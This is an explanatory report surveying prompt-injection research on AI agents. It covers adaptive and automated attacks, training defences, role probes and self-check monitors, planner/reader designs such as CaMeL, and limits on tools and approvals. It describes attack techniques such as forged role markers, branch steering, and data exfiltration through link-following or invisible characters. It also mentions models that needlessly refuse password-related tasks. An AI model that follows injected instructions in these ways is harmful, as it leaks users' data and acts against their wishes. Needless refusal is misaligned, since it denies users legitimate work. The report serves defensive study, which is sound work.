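Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so these percentages do not forecast what would happen to a defended product. They chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence and deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Some of their attacks also used information that a stranger sending an email would not have, such as a detector's confidence score. A defence that forces an attacker to spend days on each victim may be worth having,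 although an attacker who can reuse the result on many victims would not be deterred for long.

A failed adaptive attack may only mean that the testers were not good enough. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A high adaptive success rate is therefore strong evidence that a defense is weak, but how convincing a low rate is depends on how much effort the testers made.

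### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

Developers also use attacks to improve their models. An automated attacker finds injections that work, and the developer trains the model to resist them. However, He and colleagues found that a larger collection of successful attacks does not always produce a more robust model.

One study compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 pairs of user and injected tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the injection counts were closer, with 1,783 for PISmith and 1,671 for RL-Hammer.

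He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Supervised training teaches the model to copy the actions it took when there was no attack. Reinforcement learning lets the model act for itself and rewards it for completing the user's task without the injected one. They tested the results on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that had played no part in the training. The table converts their percentages into the number of cases in which the most successful of the three attacks worked:

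| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one of the gaps is large. The others are one or two cases and could easily be chance. The 40 cases were also unusually hard, because the researchers picked ones that simple attacks had already broken on the untrained Qwen model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The results therefore show that more attacks do not guarantee a better defence, but they do not show that more attacks usually make it worse.

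He and colleagues suspect that the automated attackers find one trick that works and then reuse it with different wording. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text rather than in the underlying trick. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied its variety features by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences.

To compare the attacks' strategies rather than their wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. An algorithm reduced these descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how fully the list explained attacks from a separate source. If the attackers kept finding new strategies, the grade should have kept rising as their collections of successful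 injections grew. RL-Hammer's grade levelled off early, at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell.

Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the automated attacker an additional reward for each success:

reward = (1 if the attack succeeds, otherwise 0) × (1 − grade)

Here the grade depends on how well strategies already on the list explain the new attack, so a copy of a known trick scores almost nothing. PIPETTE's collections reached grades of about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average after training with PIPETTE, according to Zorz. Attacks that revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 hard cases. Qwen also completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before the training.

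This evidence for the explanation is promising but not conclusive. A language model assigned the grades, which cover only one family of outside attacks, and PIPETTE changes the training method as well as the collection. With PISmith's attacks, switching Qwen from reinforcement learning to supervised training reduced the broken cases from 19 to 5, a bigger change than switching collections. The switch in training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen completed from 60.82% to 53.61%, an effect that the attack success rate does not measure.

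### Results for recent models

Developers publish many of their injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The Anthropic card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes both the company's own tests and an outside benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the figures. For the earlier Opus 4.6 and for Fable 5, the numbers below come from summaries of Anthropic's results by the vendor Superalign and the agency Digital Applied (2026). Only rows that share the same test and conditions are comparable:

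| Test | Model | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with terminal tools, with or without extra safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% | Superalign |
| Operating a computer through its screen, no extra safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | Superalign |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | Superalign |
| The same, with extra safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 57.1% | Superalign |
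| Coding, adaptive attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| The same | Claude Fable 5 | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Gray Swan's general injection benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| The same | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Browser agent in Anthropic's own software | Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

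Success rates can depend heavily on the setting. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 78.6% in the computer-use test and 0% in the other setting. The computer-use test may have been small, since its two rates after 200 attempts match 11 and 8 out of 14. If it had 14 scenarios, each one would change the rate by about seven percentage points.

The browser result is for Opus 5 inside Anthropic's software, so it does not show how the model would do in another company's product. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The Gray Swan result is a better guide to the model itself, but some attacks still succeeded within 15 attempts.

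An improvement on one test does not always extend to others. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but on coding and computer-use safety tests the model scored between two earlier ones, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on the outside benchmark. The company has since released Fable 5.2, reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the figures in the table describe slightly older models.

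Figures for other developers' models are harder to compare with these. In the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, attacks on competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time, but Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. It gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and its attacks aim at serious outcomes such as data theft and ransomware. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses that other tests miss. Still, a single verified success shows that a model that scored zero elsewhere is not immune.

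## Training and redesigning models to separate instructions from data

Developers can train a model further on conflicts between sources, change how it encodes text to make the source more obvious, or leave the model unchanged and add a check for confusion between sources. Each approach has lowered attack success rates in some tests. It is less clear whether any of them has taught a model to track who wrote what.

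### Training on injected examples

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to give language models an equivalent of the parameterised queries that protect databases. The application supplies its instruction and data separately, and software joins them using reserved tokens. The software also deletes any text in the data that matches one of these tokens, and repeats the deletion until no matches remain, because removing one match can join the two halves of another.

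A model can still follow an instruction placed between the markers for data, so the researchers also trained it to ignore such instructions. They took a standard set of instructions with correct answers and left half of the examples unchanged. In the rest, they added an instruction from a different example to the data but kept the original correct answer. About half of these altered examples also contained a fake finished reply, which made the added instruction look like a new turn.

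The test attacks tried to make two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, print a specific word. StruQ reduced the highest success rate of any handwritten attack from 96% to no more than 2% on both models, and barely changed the quality of ordinary answers. Attacks that a program optimised for each case did much better. Gradient search, which requires the model's weights, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

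Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this weakness to the training objective. StruQ makes the right answer more likely, but a model can write so many different answers that this does little to make any particular wrong one less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. Applied to the inbox example, a training case would look like this:

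| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | The request for a summary, then the three emails, including the sentence about forwarding the doctor's letter |
| Preferred output | A summary of the three emails |
| Rejected output | A call to the mail-sending tool that forwards the letter |

Nobody has to label these pairs. A program takes the injected instruction from another training example, and the correct answer to that example becomes the rejected output. Training then minimises

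loss = −log σ( β [ log (π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log (π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here x is the input, y₊ the preferred output and y₋ the rejected one. π is the probability the model in training gives an output, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages large changes. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training leaves the summary as likely as before but makes the forwarding call e²⁰ times less likely, the bracket becomes 20, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the loss falls to about 0.13.

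SecAlign stopped every handwritten attack in the tests. The table gives the success rate of the strongest optimised attack:

| | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

*May I have your Attention?* (2025) confirms that SecAlign blocks almost all injections from the standard gradient search, but presents new attacks that exploit the model's architecture to break such defences. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues also defeated Meta SecAlign, a larger model built with an improved version of the method.

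The training pairs also treat following any instruction in the data as wrong, so they include no cases in which the user wants the assistant to act on an email. Wang, Li and colleagues found a related problem when they tested eight defences, from text filters to monitors of an agent's actions. Many failed on tasks that required the agent to act on what it read.

### Reinforcement learning on conflicts

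StruQ and SecAlign use attacks written before training begins. At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, had an attacker model write new ones while they trained GPT-5-Mini:

1. Each task starts with a high-ranked instruction that a program can check, such as including the word "kiwi" in the reply or keeping a PIN secret.
2. The attacker model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction. It tries the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, sees the result and revises, up to a fixed number of attempts.
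3. GPT-5-Mini answers the final message several times. The program scores each answer, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

The tasks are deliberately easy, so a model that fails has usually followed the wrong instruction. A model could otherwise score well by refusing whenever a password came up, so in some tasks the high-ranked message says that the password is not confidential, and a refusal counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model's average score on tests for needless refusal fell from 95% to 83%.

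Guo and colleagues define the correct behaviour as a process of elimination. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and take the roles in order of rank. Let Cᵢ be the set of replies that role i's instructions allow. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply remains; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply satisfies both, so the assistant disregards the user's request. However, the rule fails in the inbox example if it is read literally. The assistant can both summarise the inbox and forward the letter, so the instructions don't conflict and the rule does not exclude the stranger's. Excluding it requires an unstated limit on what the user has authorised, as in Kariyappa and Suh's definition of a conflict. A program cannot easily check an unstated limit, which may be why the training tasks use explicit rules.

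The training nevertheless improved resistance to prompt injection. The first three rows show how often the model behaved correctly, and the last shows how often judges preferred its replies to those of an older OpenAI model, o1:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of conflicts between instructions | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
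| CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark | 88% | 91% |
| Ordinary chats, compared with o1 | 71% | 66% |

The internal test uses a fixed set of attacks, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who adapts. The researchers therefore paid 127 people to attack the model and revise their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained version (about 52, compared with 33). A second check on the model's output reduced their success rate to 7.1%.

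This is good evidence that the model became harder to attack. But the tasks were the same types as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist a poisoned email. When the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout training. Adding the output check slowed the increase.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses Python code to produce SecAlign-style pairs. The code carries out each of two conflicting instructions for processing text, and the two outputs become the preferred and rejected answers.

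### Shortcuts that resemble role learning

A model can do well on such tests without learning roles, because the attack almost always arrives in the lower-ranked message. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, checked this by moving the attack. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on that of Wallace and colleagues. They then gave it system messages that told it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for specific investment advice. A further sentence, telling it to ignore these constraints, appeared in either the user's message or the system message. The model should disregard the sentence from the user but follow it from the system, which has the authority to lift its own rule:

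| | Refused when the user lifted the rule | Refused when the system lifted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The fine-tuned model refused almost every time, no matter which source lifted the rule. It would look secure on a standard test, but it was less sensitive to the source than before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 is old and the test had only 50 cases, so the result is better evidence of what can go wrong with this kind of training than of how current models behave.

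The researchers then looked for the cues that a model learns to use instead of roles. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be either data or a request. In one, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. After training, the model resisted 90% of one set of attacks, up from 10%. But when the researchers swapped the system and user texts, its replies hardly changed, because it had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as grammar checks, wherever they appeared.

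Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this, and resistance to the hardest set of attacks rose from 33% to 72%. It also exposed another shortcut. The model had learned to obey the text nearest the start, whatever its role. When general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the main instruction, the model's success on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences had much less effect after the instruction. The model also became less likely to follow the instruction when the researchers inserted blank tokens before it, or changed only the numbers that encode its position. The shortcut is a serious weakness because many products begin their system messages with general guidance.

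Edelman and colleagues found similarly narrow learning when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on "Who Said What", their test of whether a model can identify the source of a passage. One version learned from examples with misleading content, and the other from examples with imitation markers. The table shows how often each gave the right answer on attacks that neither had seen in training:

| Attack | No fine-tuning | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
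|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each version generalised to new attacks of the kind it had trained on, but gained little or nothing against the other kind. A developer could presumably train on both. Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist role spoofing this way, but object that such a model might still fail on a kind of imitation missing from its training. The experiment measured the model's answers about who had spoken, not whether it obeyed.

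### Building the source into every token

Wang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that models learn shortcuts because the ordinary signal of a token's role is too weak. A chat template marks the role only at the edges of a message, which may be thousands of tokens long. They propose changing the position numbers, which encode where each token is in the sequence. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. They give it position k + 1 + d instead, with a gap d of 256 or 512, and fine-tune the model on sequences numbered this way. The order of tokens within each message stays the same.

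On one set of attempts to extract the system prompt, the gap raised resistance from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Google's Gemma-2-9B, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same initial data. On another set, Llama's resistance fell from 90% to 85%. The gap also made the model less dependent on having the main instruction first. Giving the markers themselves extra training had little effect.

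Role embeddings put the source into each token more directly. A model starts by converting every token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The designer adds a second list, which the model learns in training and which is the same for all tokens with a given role:

input at position j = E(token j) + R(role j)

The word "forward" then enters the network as different numbers depending on whether it comes from the user or an email. An attacker cannot change R(role j), because the software selects it based on the text's true role. Wang, Jiang and colleagues note that one such method did well against standard attacks, but that controlled tests like theirs would better show whether it separates roles.

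ASIDE, which Zverev and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses rotation instead of addition. It rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees and leaves the instruction tokens unchanged. Rotation preserves the distances between embeddings, so two words with similar embeddings remain equally close as data. It adds no parameters, though the model still needs training to use the difference.

Multi-stream models, which Guinan Su and colleagues proposed in 2026, go furthest by replacing the single sequence. Edelman and colleagues describe the design as giving each role its own stream, which trains the model directly on which tokens came from which role. If a stranger typed a fake user turn into an email, the text would stay in the email's stream.

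Edelman and colleagues found forged markers to be a very effective attack, and they point out that studies of position gaps, role embeddings and multi-stream models report better resistance to injection but don't test this attack. These designs should help against it, since they don't rely on markers that an attacker can imitate to show where text came from, but this remains to be shown. They also only make the source easier to detect, so a model could correctly identify a sentence as coming from an untrusted source and still obey it.

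### Comparing the inferred role with the true one

Role confusion is unusually easy to check for because the software that builds the sequence has a record of every message's true source. A detector only needs to identify the source the model has inferred for a message and compare it with the true one.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a passage. This worked on ordinary role spoofing, but the extra questions add a lot of computation, and an attacker can tell the model how to answer. When injections included an instruction to attribute everything to a tool, the check caught almost none of them on Gemma 4 31B and only 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

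They then built a detector from the role probes that Ye and colleagues had developed for research. The new probe reads the model's activations and estimates, for each token, whether the model treats it as tool output. The researchers trained it on artificial conversations with real markers and random tokens as content, so it could not learn what text from users or tools usually looks like. The detector flags a whole tool result if any token in it looks too much like text from another role, so an attacker can't dilute the score by surrounding a short injection with harmless text.

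On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the role-spoofing attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, without flagging any of 2,156 clean samples. They also caught the injections that had defeated the direct question. Probes trained on actual injections did worse. These figures use the threshold that worked best on the test data, so a deployed detector would probably do slightly worse. The tests also did not include attacks optimised to fool the probe. The method requires access to the model's activations, which large developers have for their own models. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

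The probes' main limitation is that they detect only impersonation. If an agent follows an attacker's edits to a README while correctly treating the file as tool output, the probes have no mismatch to detect. They may also miss attacks outside such delegated tasks, since Russinovich's measurements suggest that an injection can succeed without the model fully mistaking it for the user's words.

### Asking the model to check itself

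A model can often recognise a conflict even when it fails to act on it, as Gemma did with the request for French. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh used this ability in two monitors that require no training.

The input monitor is a second run of the same model that reads the conversation while the first run writes the reply. It checks only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If so, the software discards the reply, adds a warning after the message and starts again. The output monitor checks the reply after it is drafted and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a higher-ranked instruction. It can therefore catch cases that the input monitor cannot, in which the model reasons correctly but writes the wrong reply.

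| | Input monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in median response time on Gemma | 17% | 48% |
| Formatting conflicts detected by GPT-5.3 | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| False warnings by Claude Sonnet 4.6, formatting tasks without a conflict | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| False warnings by Claude Sonnet 4.6, safety tasks without a conflict | 0.4% | 20.8% |
| Reduction in successful adaptive attacks on GPT-5.3 | 45% | 30% |

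False warnings were much rarer on Gemma and GPT-5.3, at 2.4% or less. On AgentDojo, both monitors eliminated Gemma's few failures without reducing the number of tasks completed. GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no failures to prevent.

On fixed formatting conflicts, the output monitor gave the best result for GPT-5.3, reducing failures by 86%. Under adaptive attacks, in which an attacker model could revise its message up to eight times, the input monitor did best, reducing failures by 45%, while the output monitor reduced them by only 30%. The two tests also used different tasks, so adaptation may not explain the whole drop.

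When adaptive attacks succeeded against the input monitor, it had almost always detected the conflict, but the model broke the rule despite the warning. The output monitor more often misjudged a draft that broke the rule as compliant. A product could block the reply when the input monitor detects a conflict, instead of warning the model. That would stop many of these attacks, but each false alarm would block a legitimate request.

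### Recognising sources or recognising attacks

The experiments with swapped roles and the lack of transfer between kinds of fine-tuning lend some support to Ye and colleagues' claim that current models memorise attacks instead of perceiving roles. Training can evidently improve test scores without teaching a model to track where text comes from. Ye and colleagues add that a model that learns to distrust text resembling its own reasoning will also distrust its real reasoning. That reasoning would then have less influence on the model's behaviour and be a less reliable guide to it.

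However, memorising suspicious phrases does not explain all the improvements. SecAlign's training used only simple handwritten attacks, yet its models resisted optimised attack strings that were close to nonsense. The trained GPT-5-Mini held up better against people who invented attacks as they went, and it improved on types of task absent from its training.

These results do not show that the models had learned to distinguish roles. In SecAlign's tests, the injection came after the legitimate instruction, so a model that followed the first instruction and ignored later ones would also have done well. IH-Challenge includes tasks with non-confidential passwords, which a model would fail if it refused to discuss any password. However, these tasks change what the high-ranked message says while keeping the same requester.

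Other evidence suggests that models can distinguish roles to some extent. Most of the model families that Zhan and colleagues tested gave real special tokens more authority than imitations, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 were less likely to carry out a task when it came from an injection than when it came from the user. Models therefore probably have a weak ability to tell who is speaking, rather than only memorising attacks, but the content and position of text and imitation markers can override it.

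Attack success rates alone cannot show whether a new defence changes how a model represents roles or only adds more patterns for it to recognise. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check this. Developers could also repeat the role swap on their current models, giving the same instruction once in a role with authority and once in a role without it. A model that had learned roles would follow the instruction only when the role had authority.

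## Limiting what a misled model can do

Training has made models harder to mislead, but it doesn't always work, so designers also limit what a misled model can do. In the inbox example, an assistant that has no way to send mail cannot forward the doctor's letter, no matter who it thinks is asking.

### The case for expecting some attacks to succeed

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues for this approach. It says that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that fix SQL injection, because they only predict the next token. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data, adds a distinction between the two that the underlying technology does not make.

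David C therefore prefers to treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose designers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He recommends four steps:

- Awareness. Developers and the people responsible for the risk should know that no product will remove it.
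- Secure design. Designers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and should restrict those tools with ordinary software rather than another model.
- Making attacks harder. Marking outside text as data helps, but blocking known phrases does not, because an attacker can always reword them.
- Monitoring. An attacker usually has to refine an attack, so records of failed tool calls can reveal one early.

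He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger cannot read the user's letters or send mail in the user's name, so a model reading the stranger's email should not be able to either. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the assistant from answering the colleague once it opened the stranger's message. More elaborate designs avoid this by applying the rule to only one part of the system.

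### Whether better models could remove the problem

The word "inherently" is open to challenge. A small network can identify the true speaker from the special tokens, and Edelman and colleagues regard models' failure to do so as an ordinary failure to generalise, which better training might correct. Ye and colleagues provide evidence that this would help. In their 626 attempts with imitation reasoning, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group the model confused least with its own reasoning and 90% in the group it confused most. However, half of these attempts were rewritten to remove the imitated style, so the groups differed in wording as well as confusion.

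Knowing who wrote a passage does not settle whether to act on it. An agent that installs a malicious package named in a README may know exactly where the advice came from. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, compare such an agent to people who follow troubleshooting advice from the internet without checking it. They describe this as ambiguity that "even a theoretically perfect model cannot resolve without human input".

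The two sides have evidence about different attacks. The research on speaker identification suggests that impersonation is a fixable weakness, although no model that Edelman and colleagues tested has overcome it. *Trident* (2026) supports the rejoinder. It describes an agent whose planning model never reads outside text and so cannot mistake it for the user's words. Some attacks still led this agent to propose the attacker's action, mostly when the user had let an email or document determine what to do. The NCSC's practical advice therefore holds even if its claim about what models can learn is wrong.

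### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle the inbox example as follows:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the day's emails, has them summarised and shows the result.
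2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the mail-reading tool and stores the emails in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns a summary. The stranger's sentence may mislead it, but it can only return text.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. The summary inherits the labels of all three emails.
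5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call according to its arguments and their labels.

The program never calls the mail-sending tool, so the stranger cannot get the letter forwarded. The labels matter when the user wants something sent. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the doctor's letter to an address a clinic supplied by email. The program now includes a call to send mail, and the stranger might trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. A policy could deny the call because the address came from an untrusted email and its owner is not permitted to read the letter.

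### What the separation costs

*Trident* includes a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo, alongside an undefended agent and FIDES, a related design that hides untrusted values from the planner but lets it choose one action at a time. It also introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to outside text. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. Where a design asks for approval, the attack rates assume that the user grants every request:

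| | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject: tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

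CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about half as many AgentDojo tasks as the undefended agent. The ratio was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where CaMeL completed 46.4% of tasks and the undefended agent completed 86.6%. Both resisted every attack in that test, so it doesn't show that CaMeL improved security.

Much of CaMeL's loss in task completion seems to come from its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. On ReplanInject, CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed the task in 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, a policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the program needed.

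### What a fixed plan leaves open

CaMeL fixes which actions an agent can take, but outside text can still affect what those actions contain. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An instruction in a calendar entry cannot add a recipient, but it can rewrite the message. Likewise, the stranger in the inbox example could make the summary misleading.

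Outside text can also influence which of the actions allowed by the plan an agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it must write branches for everything that might appear. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. But a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could make the agent follow the branch for closing such notices, and its click then opened the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". Policies do little to prevent it, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

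Garby and colleagues found that the labels can fail too. In a simplified example, a variable starts as "rich", and the program changes it to "not rich" if the customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, that line never runs, so CaMeL does not label the variable as secret, even though its value now reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues also built an agent whose label tracking has a computer-checked proof. On the banking tasks, it completed about as many as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

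Protecting each agent separately does not always protect the group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents: one that read a database, one that sent notifications and one that coordinated the other two. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator's program inserted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

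Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Separate protection already stopped nearly all of these attacks, so multi-CaMeL's main benefit is closing a gap that an attacker could target. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

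CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before it runs. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network, CaMeLoT can find any path through the program that skips the approval and have the privileged model repair the program.

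### Fewer tools and fewer combinations

Simpler limits can be added without a new architecture. Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the powers its task requires. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the tools for its current task and, for sensitive tools, adding previews, confirmation and a way to undo the action. For example, an assistant that summarises an inbox would have permission to read the day's mail, but not to open older messages or send new ones.

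A short list of tools can still be dangerous if the agent can use them on anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that can only search for files and move them. An injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The limits therefore have to cover which files the assistant can move and where. They may also have to cover sequences of actions, since several payments can each stay below a cap but together exceed it.

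Willison focuses on a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the data and send it out. The assistant in the inbox example has all three. He is particularly concerned about users who connect tools from different suppliers, because each tool may be safe alone and no supplier controls the combination.

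Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, and outbound communication is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound network requests. It does not stop injections from reaching the model or distorting its answers. Cutting off communication also does not stop an agent from deleting files or opening a user's windows.

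Partial restrictions often leave attackers a way to extract data. Willison collects several examples in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved sites, but one of them was Anthropic's own file service, so an attacker could have the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. In another case, Claude's web tool could not visit an address the model had composed, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude revealed the user's name by following the links that spelled it. Anthropic has since fixed that flaw.

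### When a person approves each action

Many products require the user's approval before an agent does something risky. This works only if the user reads the request and can tell from it that the action is dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests in its coding agent. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session with one request replaced by a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing approvals with an automatic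 check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Users seem to pay more attention when they review a whole plan. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety.

Even an attentive user can approve an attack that looks harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email assistant that drafts a reply for the user to check. An injection could make the assistant encode private information in invisible characters, so the user would see the right recipient and an ordinary message. Willison describes a software package whose instructions include a step for the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it runs steals data. A user could catch this only by inspecting the program.

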